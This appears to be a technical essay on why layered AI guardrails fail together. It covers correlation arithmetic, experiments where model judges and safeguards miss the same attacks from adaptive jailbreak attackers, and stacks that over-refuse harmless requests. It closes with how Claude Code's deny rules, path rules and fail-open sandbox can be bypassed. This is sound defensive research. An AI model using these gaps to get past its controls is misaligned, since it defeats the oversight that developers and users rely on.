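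Extra versions did improve reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three versions failed on average 0.004% of the time, about 18 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the expected improvement would have been several hundred times. The experiment tested versions of one small program on randomly generated inputs, whereas people who attack guardrails choose their inputs.

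### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee had proposed an explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and colleagues set out the model. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Suppose two teams work so separately that, on any particular input, their failures really are independent. The chance that both fail on $x$ is then $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over all inputs gives

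$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term comes from simple multiplication. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose 80% of the attacks on a shop's assistant are in English, where each of two filters misses 1%, and 20% are in Telugu, where each misses 46%. Each filter then misses 10% overall. The filters err independently within each language, but together they miss 4.2% of all attacks because both are weak in Telugu. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts to the defences in use, would write only in Telugu and get through 21% of the time.

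Avoiding this requires layers that tend to miss different attacks. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. The extra term becomes the covariance between two difficulty functions, which can be negative. Suppose the shop replaces its second filter with one that misses 12% of English attacks but only 2% of Telugu ones. Like the old filter, it misses 10% of attacks overall, but the new pair misses only 0.28%, less than the 1% expected if the filters failed independently. Even an attacker who writes only in Telugu gets through less than 1% of the time.

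Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a favourable negative correlation in a real application without measuring it. They also note that adding a very different but much less reliable second method can leave a system worse off than using the better method twice. A developer choosing a second filter therefore needs to know its miss rate on the attacks that the first one misses, which can't be read from its miss rate on a general test set.

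### Shared failures in AI systems

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started producing many versions of a program again because language models have made each version cheap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two teams repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents that year and found that the agents' programs often failed together.

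Ghanem attributes this to models sharing training data, ancestors and training methods. A model that tends to write a particular flaw may also tend to overlook it when checking code. Buying the checker from a different company removes only part of the overlap, because both companies may have trained on the same public text. Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together. To test this for a given builder and checker, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would mean the two fail independently, and a higher ratio would mean they share blind spots.

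Ghanem also argues that fixed-rule tools can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. By the same reasoning, the shop's refund cap is a better backup for its input filter than a second filter that the same wording might fool.

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment, the effort to make AI systems that don't cause harm. They check seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. As examples of failure modes, developers may be unwilling to accept a technique's cost or loss of performance, or AI capabilities may jump faster than the technique can handle. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many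 failure modes, although the overlap varies. If that is right, a less reliable technique that fails in unusual circumstances may deserve more research than a better one that fails along with the rest.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and includes no measured failure rates. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls that operate around a model, which they consider promising because these controls differ from the techniques they compare. Their conclusion therefore applies more to trained refusals than to filters or spending caps.

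### Routes that no layer inspects

A correlation calculated from a test set describes only the routes in the test. Suppose a stack misses 1% of the attacks it inspects, but 10% of all attacks arrive by a route that no layer inspects, such as the tool results that Bedrock's Converse leaves unscanned. The share that gets through is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 10.9\%$$

Improving the existing layers hardly helps. If they missed only 0.01% of the attacks they inspect, 10.01% of all attacks would still get through. Adding a mediocre filter that misses 10% of attacks on the open route would cut the original share of successful attacks from 10.9% to 1.9%. The 10% share of attacks taking the open route describes only past traffic, and all attackers can use that route once they discover it.

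Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how often different attacks get through a stack of guardrails, using invented detection rates. The model refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 6% get through. When the injection is hidden in a retrieved document, the model alone lets 80% through. The input filter lowers this only to 76%, because it doesn't examine retrieved content, and the output filter lowers it to 42%. The figure falls to 4.2% only after a design change, in which a separate model with no permissions reads the document and passes on only a structured summary.

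In one example, the model and both filters always let through a request for a document that the user isn't allowed to see. Only an access rule on the document stops it, so the other three layers add no protection against this attack. Listing each attack with the layers that can detect it would make this problem obvious.

### False alarms add up

If any layer can block a message, a harmless message has to get past all of them. Five independent layers that each flag 2% of harmless messages together flag

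$$1-(1-0.02)^5 = 9.6\%$$

For a shop that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day, that means 96 blocked messages instead of 20. Correlation between the layers lowers this number. If all the layers flagged the same harmless messages, the total would stay at 2%. A second filter therefore tends to add more protection, but also more false alarms, the more it differs from the first.

A good reply to this objection is to make each layer less sensitive. In the earlier shop example, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its miss rate from 10% to 40% and cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. Three independent classifiers set to 0.9 would together miss 6.4% of attacks and wrongly flag 1.5% of legitimate requests, which beats a single classifier set to 0.5 on both counts. But if all three missed the same attacks, they would still miss 40%. A developer who raises the thresholds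 because the stack has several layers is therefore relying on the layers being independent, perhaps without realising it.

### How people can make redundancy backfire

The formulas so far assume that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. Sagan questioned this assumption for nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk of a security failure.

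Sagan gave three reasons. The first was common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several protections. For instance, each additional guard might secretly help an attacker past the rest. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman illustrates common-mode error with the DC-10 airliner, where a single event could cut the redundant hydraulic lines. The second reason was social shirking, in which people make less effort because they think someone else will catch the problem. The third was overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because the system seems safer.

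All three can occur in an AI stack. If the input and output filters use the same underlying model, one weakness can defeat both. The employee who approves refunds may check less carefully, trusting the filters to have removed any fraud. And the developer may give the assistant more power. Suppose one filter misses 10% of attacks and the shop caps refunds at $500, so an attempted fraud costs at most $50 on average. The shop adds a second filter, multiplies the miss rates to get 1%, and raises the cap to $1,500, expecting an average loss of at most $15. If the filters' misses have a correlation of 0.4, the average loss could be as high as $69, which is more than the $50 maximum with one filter, even though the second filter catches some attacks that the first misses.

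Other researchers accepted parts of Sagan's argument. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance and can't be treated like spare components. But more guards also make it possible to require two people for every sensitive action, so a single insider has a harder time doing damage. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

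In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) complained that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman divides related failures into those where one component's failure causes another's and those with a common outside cause. The two kinds need different fixes. If a slow input filter uses up the time allowed for the output filter, which then fails open, the developer can give each filter its own time limit. Separate time limits won't help if both filters fail because their cloud provider is down.

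### When an exact filter is impossible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some policies no perfect filter can exist. Such a filter would make this arithmetic unnecessary. The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes an output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

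Their theorem assumes the language model can produce every finite string of characters. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given string is forbidden.

An exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To check a string, an algorithm can search through the model's prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that produces the string. The search must eventually succeed because the model can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the string to the guard, which returns the correct verdict. The search and the guard together therefore decide the policy, so a policy that no algorithm can decide has no exact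 guard.

Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, someone could list and correct them to produce an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on code that would ever delete the customer database is undecidable. Given any program, a developer could write a second one that simulates the first and deletes the database if the simulation finishes. A guard that could always determine from the text whether the second program will delete the database could also determine whether the first finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

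The theorem's assumption about the model matters because commercial models stop at a maximum length and so have finitely many possible outputs. Any policy on a finite set is decidable, since a table could list every forbidden output. That table would be impossibly large, but the theorem doesn't rule out a more practical exact guard for a particular system. Amer and colleagues stress that it also doesn't show that guardrails are ineffective.

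Undecidability also doesn't set a minimum for the average error rate, so a guard can be wrong about infinitely many possible outputs and still make very few errors in practice. For example, a guard could use a finite list of outputs that covers 99% of ordinary use, pass the permitted ones on the list and block everything else. It would let no forbidden output through and wrongly block at most 1% of ordinary outputs, even if the policy is undecidable. However, someone has to classify the list correctly, and no single algorithm can do that for every possible list when the policy is undecidable.

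Losses can also be serious when the average error is low, because attackers don't choose outputs at random. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the product of the share of uses that come from attackers, the attackers' success rate, and the smallest loss from a successful attack. If a shop receives 20 attacks a day, 10% succeed and each success costs at least $95, it should expect to lose at least $190 a day, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary messages.

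Exact enforcement is easier for actions than for text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. This holds even when no guard could predict from a program's text whether it will attempt a banned action, because the monitor only has to recognise the action when the program is about to take it. The shop's refund cap works this way, but it exactly enforces only the rule as written.

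## Experiments that measure whole stacks

To use the two-layer formula, a developer needs to know how often two layers miss the same attacks, which only an experiment can measure. Two studies from 2026 ran several layers on the same cases and counted the joint misses. One tested fixed rules and model judges on a set of agent actions. The other tested seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker, both individually and combined.

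### One rule layer and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests controls that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, such as a shell command or a change to a cloud account. The test set has 1,119 labelled actions, of which a control should block 560, allow 379 and attach a warning to 180. Yang left out the warning cases and calculated miss rates from the 560 dangerous ones.

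One layer was a set of pattern rules from AgentTrust, a program that Yang wrote and described in an earlier report. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that read the proposed action and return a verdict. Three were Anthropic models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus tiers, and the fourth came from OpenAI.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the actions, or eight, would get past both. Seven did, or 1.3%. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%, so if the two judges' misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions, or six, would get past both judges. Instead, 29 did, or 5.2%. The rules stop 88% of the dangerous actions that get past the Opus judge, while the Haiku judge stops only about half.

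Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does:

$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{joint miss rate})}{\text{average of } \ln(\text{each layer's miss rate})}$$

For the Haiku and Opus judges,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} = 1.32$$

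A developer who uses these two judges gets the protection of about one and a third independent ones. The rules and the Opus judge together give the protection of 2.06 independent layers. The table gives the joint misses for several stacks. It has two sets of figures because a layer can also send an action to a person for review, which Yang scored as a catch in one set and as a miss in the other.

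| Stack | Joint misses out of 560, review scored as a catch | Joint misses, review scored as a miss | Equivalent layers (catch / miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 29 (5.2%) | 35 (6.3%) | 1.32 / 1.32 |
| Haiku and OpenAI judges | 6 (1.1%) | 31 (5.5%) | 1.40 / 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 (0.9%) | 19 (3.4%) | 1.79 / 1.65 |
| Rules and Opus judge | 7 (1.3%) | 7 (1.3%) | 2.06 / 2.09 |
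| Rules and all four judges | 2 (0.4%) | 2 (0.4%) | 2.25 / 2.77 |

The count can be misleadingly high when one layer is much weaker than the other. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 50%, including all of those the first one misses. The weaker layer adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.74. Yang therefore reports each count next to its floor, the value it would take if the layers' misses overlapped completely. For the rules and the Opus judge the floor is 1.06, so their count of 2.06 does reflect differences in which attacks they miss.

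Seven joint misses are too few to prove independence, though. Yang set a threshold for independence in advance, and none of the four pairs of rules and judge met it. Combining the test set's three collections also lowers the overall correlation. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections but 53% in the third, which covers cloud accounts, identity systems and automated software builds, while the judges missed relatively few there. When Yang allowed for the differences between collections, a judge's odds of missing an action were between 1.7 and 4 times as high if the rules had missed it too. With so few cases, that could be chance, or it could be a weak correlation that doesn't show in the combined figures.

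The overlap between judges is on firmer ground, and buying them from different companies did little to reduce it. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and paired with the OpenAI judge it came to only 1.26 equivalent layers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap on a quite different task. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling turns that into a number of effective votes:

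$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli's count applies to panels that decide by majority. In a stack of guardrails, one layer is enough to block, so Kohli's count isn't interchangeable with Yang's.

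### Better rules that added nothing

Yang had also written an extra pack of rules for cloud services. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a June report on the second version of the program, found that the pack raised the rules' accuracy on the cloud collection from 48% to 56%. The whole gain came from actions with a recognisable signature, such as a command that makes stored files public. Accuracy stayed at 29% on database threats and at 50% on supply-chain threats, such as a tampered software package. In those categories the danger depends on where the data is going or what it is for, so a pattern that blocks a harmful command also blocks harmless ones that look the same.

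In the October study, the pack cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%. Nearly all of this gain came on the cloud collection, but the number of commands there that both the rules and the judge missed did not change with any of the four judges Yang tested. The additional commands the pack caught were ones that look dangerous, and every judge was already catching those.

For the rules and the Haiku judge on the cloud collection, the count of equivalent layers fell from 2.03 to 1.81, although the pair let through the same two actions as before. The formula compares the joint miss rate with the individual ones, so the stack looks less efficient when one layer improves and the stack as a whole doesn't. A developer who chose layers by this number alone would choose the worse rules.

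Yang's other comparisons also show that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value. A second rule engine missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself but still added nine catches to stacks of three judges, where the cloud pack added none. Across the four ways of choosing three judges, the main rule layer caught a total of 86 actions that the three had missed, and the remaining judge caught 22. These totals count "review" as a miss.

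The cloud pack result rests on fewer than 20 newly caught actions, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. A pack aimed at something the judges overlook could do much better. To write one, a developer would have to start from the actions that the whole stack missed rather than those that the rules missed.

### Does "send to a person" count as a catch?

The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, far more than any other layer. It missed only 1.4% of the 560 if review counts as a catch, which made it the best of the judges, but 9.8% if review counts as a miss, about as many as the Haiku and Opus judges. Adding it to the three Anthropic judges caught 21 more actions, or 13 without the eight it only sent to review.

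Yang counted five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and each time counting review as a catch favoured the judge that referred the most. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show which scoring is right. For a deployed stack, that depends on what happens to a referred action. If the online shop holds every referred refund until an employee has checked it, a referral is worth about as much as the employee's judgement. If the software lets a refund through when nobody has looked at it for an hour, many referrals only delay a miss. The accuracy of a miss rate that includes referrals therefore depends partly on the shop's staff.

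### A different model from the one requested

Yang sent the test actions to the Opus judge in 112 batches and requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 50 of the batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the field in each call's record that names the model that answered. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection but only 32% of those in AgentTrust's original test set. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause.

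Yang had planned to discard the batches from the less common version, expecting only a few. Discarding them would have removed half of the dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also analysed the two versions separately. The correlation with the rules was near zero for both.

Changing the model version can affect a single layer much more. In the main experiment, the Sonnet judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge missed only 21 dangerous actions but wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless ones. If a provider switched between these versions, a developer would get a different trade-off between misses and false alarms without changing any threshold.

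The numbers also varied when the model version stayed the same. An earlier set of verdicts, which Yang had recorded as coming from the same Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. The instructions and the way of submitting the actions differed somewhat between the two runs. Individual miss rates varied considerably across all these runs, but two judges still overlapped heavily, while a judge and the rules overlapped little.

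### Yang's stake in the result

AgentTrust combines pattern rules with an optional model judge, the combination that did well in the experiment. Yang (2026) reports in *AgentTrust* that the program is free under an open-source licence and that commercial licences are available on request. All three collections of actions also come from the AgentTrust project. Yang had adjusted the rules after trying them on the largest collection, though this changed the verdict on only one of its dangerous actions.

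The best check on this is Yang's test of the rules and the three Anthropic judges on RedCode-Exec, a set of risky code snippets from another research team. Every layer missed most of the 558 snippets that all the judges assessed. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules therefore still overlapped less with a judge than another judge did, but they were far from independent.

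Yang is open about most of this. The paper lists seven conclusions that Yang reached during the analysis and later withdrew, including the claim that rules and judges are independent. The verdicts and analysis scripts are public, so other researchers can recompute the main figures, but Yang shares the cloud collection's commands only on request.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Yang's test actions were fixed in advance and weren't rewritten to get past the layers. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, used an automated attacker that adapts to the safeguard it faces. They tested seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. Two are filters for statistically unusual text, and two are probes that read the model's internal activity. The others are a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers, an added instruction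 that encourages refusal, and a procedure that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and uses the majority result.

The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the attack three times. Against Vicuna with no safeguard, the attacker succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut that to 3%. With any one of the other six safeguards, the attacker still succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time, and only the majority procedure made a clear difference.

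People can mean several things when they say that two safeguards "fail together", and Alotaibi and colleagues measure three of them separately:

1. **The same behaviours are vulnerable.** The attacker works on each safeguard separately and may use a different prompt each time. The researchers then compare which of the 100 requests got through.
2. **The same inputs fail.** Every safeguard receives identical prompts, as it would in a real stack, and the researchers compare which prompts got through.
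3. **The assembled stack fails.** The attacker works on all the safeguards at once, and the researchers count the successes.

A developer with a deployed stack ultimately cares about only the last of these quantities, but someone who tests the layers separately can calculate only the other two.

#### Vulnerability to the same requests

Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, but these figures are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Because the attacker's search involves chance, Alotaibi and colleagues also compared repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard, and those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Even without safeguards, some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and the attacker succeeds on much the same ones every time.

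A pair of safeguards would need a correlation above this baseline to give a developer evidence about that particular pair. The highest correlation exceeded the baseline by 0.026, but the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so no pair stood out. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for software in 1985, with program inputs instead of harmful requests.

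The safeguards could still be far from independent, but the baseline result means that these correlations can't be used to decide which two safeguards share a blind spot. The first version of the study, from August 2026, lacked this baseline. It also let some searches reuse the same random choices, so two safeguards could appear to fail together because the same search had run twice. The November revision fixed both problems. Yang cites the August correlations as agreeing with the overlap between judges, and that comparison is now weaker evidence.

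#### Failure on the same prompts

The researchers next gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts that the attacker had produced. The failures of one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The other text filter blocked 7 and the other probe 30, while the guard model blocked 786. These filters and probes, four of the seven layers, were running as intended. Alotaibi and colleagues had set their thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and nearly all of the attacker's prompts stayed below them.

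A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but the results were nearly the same without it, because Llama 2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. To find this out, the researchers had to run the same prompts with no safeguard, a comparison that is easy to leave out.

#### Failure of the assembled stack

A developer can estimate the weakness of a stack without attacking it as a whole, by counting the requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. The table compares this estimate with the results of attacking the whole stack.

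| Model and stack | Estimated attack success | Measured attack success | Success against the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, the two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2, six safeguards without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

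In the stacks without the guard model, the estimate was always too optimistic. On Vicuna, six safeguards together beat the best single one, but by less than half the improvement a developer would have calculated. On Llama 2, the six did no better than one. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded too rarely to tell the estimate from the measurement.

Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards that interact, but chance in the attack probably explains much of it. Suppose two safeguards do nothing at all. Each separate attack succeeds on 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs is 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both runs succeed on

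$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 = 67\%$$

of the requests. The estimate therefore credits two useless safeguards with stopping 7% of requests, when the attacker just happened to fail on those in one of the two runs. The measured gap for the two text filters was also about 7 percentage points. Either explanation leaves the developer with the same problem, since a real attacker can try again.

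#### Harmless prompts that the stack refused

The interaction is much clearer for harmless requests. Alotaibi and colleagues ran 100 of them through each safeguard on Vicuna, and at least one safeguard refused 60 of them. A developer would therefore expect the stack to refuse 60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone.

Adding the safeguards' separate refusal rates doesn't give the stack's rate, because two of them, the added instruction and the majority procedure, also change what the model writes. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. Even treating the refusals as independent gives a combined rate of only 81%. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set chosen to test for excessive caution.

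The full stack on Llama 2 had the best security result in the table, letting through none of 300 attempted attacks, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets. Llama 2 was already refusing half of the first set before the researchers added any safeguards.

#### Strength depends on the attacker

In tests by Alotaibi and colleagues, one kind of automated attacker succeeded against the guard model 3% of the time. A second kind succeeded 19% of the time, although it made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. One of the text filters stopped every prompt of one type and none of another. A figure such as "blocks 97% of attacks" therefore describes performance against a particular attacker, and developers who multiply miss rates from different vendors' tests may be combining results against unrelated attackers. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and *STACK*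 (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can also defeat a staged pipeline of safeguards.

### How the two studies fit together

Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms. Alotaibi and colleagues combined text statistics, internal probes, a guard model and an added instruction in one stack, but most of these layers did not help. Both studies can be right because a different mechanism helps only if the layer catches something. Yang's rules caught 87% of the dangerous actions overall, and the test used a fixed set of commands, so no attacker could adapt to avoid the rules. Four of Alotaibi and colleagues' safeguards almost never acted on the prompts. Yang's cloud collection falls in between. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions there, so even if they were perfectly independent of a judge, they would still let through about half of what the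 judge missed.

The studies also measure different kinds of overlap. The judges in Yang's experiment all received the same actions, so the luck of an attacker's search can't explain why they missed the same ones. Shared difficulty can explain some of the overlap, and Yang's estimates of its contribution range from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Neither study can show that two model-based layers share a particular flaw. This doesn't affect the joint miss rate, because an action that both judges miss gets through even if they missed it only because it was hard.

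The age of the models also matters, because Vicuna and Llama 2 are small and several years old, while Yang's judges are far more capable. A stronger model might leave the safeguards less to do if it is the main model, and it might also make a better guard. But Yang's judges never faced an adaptive attacker, so their miss rates may understate the misses in a product that people have a reason to attack. Separating these effects would take an experiment that combines current models, fixed rules and an adaptive attacker.

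### Harmless documents that change a verdict

A layer's miss rate can also change without an attack or a version change. When a product adds retrieved documents to the prompt, a guardrail may receive them along with the user's message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect on five guardrail models (three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI). The researchers gave each model the same harmful requests with and without harmless text from Wikipedia.

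The added text changed about 11% of verdicts on users' requests and 8% of verdicts on models' answers. For requests, 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The guardrail newly missed roughly 8% of harmful requests and newly caught 3%, so its miss rate rose by about 5 percentage points. For answers, the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 64% of the changes were for the worse. A single document was enough to cause many of the changes, and adding more had little further effect.

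With harmless requests, the effect was mostly the opposite. The Wikipedia text changed about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, and false alarms fell overall. She and colleagues suggest that ordinary informative text makes the guardrails more likely to return "safe", whatever the request is. The effect is much like an unintended increase in the threshold for flagging.

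Two simple remedies helped only a little. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about half a percentage point for requests and one and a half points for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the changed verdicts on requests were harmful. The experiments used only one source of documents and five guardrails, so other guardrails may be more robust.

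This matters for stacks because the same document can reach several layers. If the shop's assistant retrieves a long, friendly email and the developer passes it to both the input filter and the output filter, the email could push both towards "safe" at once. Testing the two filters on short customer messages wouldn't reveal that.

### From laboratory stacks to deployed ones

A laboratory stack can disprove a general assumption, because one counterexample is enough. Yang's 29 joint misses mean a developer can't assume that two capable judges multiply their protection, and the refusals on Vicuna mean nobody can assume that false alarms at worst add up. The experiments can also show which comparisons a developer is likely to forget, such as running the same attacks with every safeguard switched off.

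These experiments can't supply the miss rate of a particular product. Yang's figures for single layers changed with the model version and even with how the actions were submitted. Alotaibi and colleagues studied only single-message attempts to get forbidden answers, not prompt injection or long conversations. In both experiments every layer received every case, so neither could reveal a route that no layer inspects, like the tool results that Bedrock's Converse skips. Neither included filters that time out or employees who approve whatever is on the screen. The only deterministic controls Yang tested were pattern rules. Nobody tested a spending cap, which might complement a judge much better.

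The mix of cases also differs. Half of Yang's test actions were dangerous, whereas nearly everything a working agent does is harmless. In the repeated test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest misses of the three Anthropic judges and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless actions. For an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, that would mean about 200 false alarms. A team might well respond by loosening the judge or switching it to detect mode, and its stack would then differ from the one that did well in the laboratory.

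## Written rules and enforced controls in deployed agents

Unlike laboratory researchers, a developer who relies on a coding agent may not know which controls are switched on. A rule such as "never publish this package" can go in a text file that the model reads or in a settings file that the software around the model enforces. The rule can look equally firm in both, but only the setting can stop a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both kinds of file and a sandbox.

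### An instruction, a permission rule and a sandbox

Claude Code loads a text file named CLAUDE.md into the model's prompt at the start of every session. Developers fill it with build commands, coding conventions and prohibitions. Anthropic calls the contents "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably. If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. A rule in this file against publishing is therefore no stronger than the shop's system-prompt rule.

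When the model requests a tool call, such as running a command, Claude Code checks it against the developer's permission rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad denial overrides any narrower exception in the allow list. Anthropic states that these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so they still apply after a prompt injection.

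A deny rule matches the text of a command, but there is usually more than one way to start the same program. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of the command the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules against reading a file similarly cover Claude Code's own file tools and the common file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly.

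Some files and rules that look like controls do nothing or protect the wrong folder. Cursor and Junie have ignore files, so a developer might add one named .claudeignore, but it has no effect in Claude Code. A rule that denies searches of one folder also has no effect if the developer writes it under the search tool's name, because Claude Code checks searches only against the rules for reading. On most systems, a path that starts with a slash begins at the top of the disk, but in a permission rule its starting folder depends on which settings file contains the rule. A developer who denies access to "/secrets" in the personal settings file therefore protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory and leaves the project's secrets folder readable.

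The sandbox closes some of these gaps because the operating system enforces it on the running process, whatever the command's text. It limits which files a shell command, and any program the command starts, can reach and which internet domains they can contact. But the sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic notes that it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points, such as before a tool call) all run outside it. Once turned on, the sandbox's default settings let a command write to the project folder and a few other places, and read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords.

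The sandbox also fails open. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless the developer has changed a setting to make the program quit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside. In the standard manual mode the developer has to approve this, but an allow rule that matches the command approves it automatically, so a rule added to save a few clicks also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

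One command in Claude Code shows whether the instruction file has loaded, and another starts an audit of the file for outdated instructions, references to missing files and contradictions. Anthropic's description of the audit doesn't mention looking for prohibitions that no permission rule enforces.

### How many written rules have a matching control

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how often Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce a security rule in a CLAUDE.md file. A control counted as a match only if a developer could set it up without writing code and it covered the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and whoever has to approve it. A control that would also block many safe actions didn't count.

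Yan found the files with a GitHub search on August 14, 2026. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, so the sample wasn't random. Yan examined 647 repositories and kept 481 files, leaving out copies, very short files and files that weren't mainly in English. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classified 870 of these segments as security rules, and 144 of those rules (16.6%) as having a matching control.

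Two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the segments without seeing the model's answers. Both considered 115 of them security rules, and they agreed on whether a control matched for 111 of those. Their reconciled labels confirmed only about 35% of the model's matches, partly because Yan had told the model to count doubtful cases as matches. The model had also missed about a third of the real security rules. Correcting for its errors leaves just over 50 matches among nearly 1,160 rules, or 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

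Under a looser standard, which only required a control to reach the right command, path or domain, one practitioner's labels gave 14.3%. Yan reports a range of about 4% to 16% and treats 4.4% as the main result. The range is wide because people can reasonably disagree about how much of a rule a control must cover.

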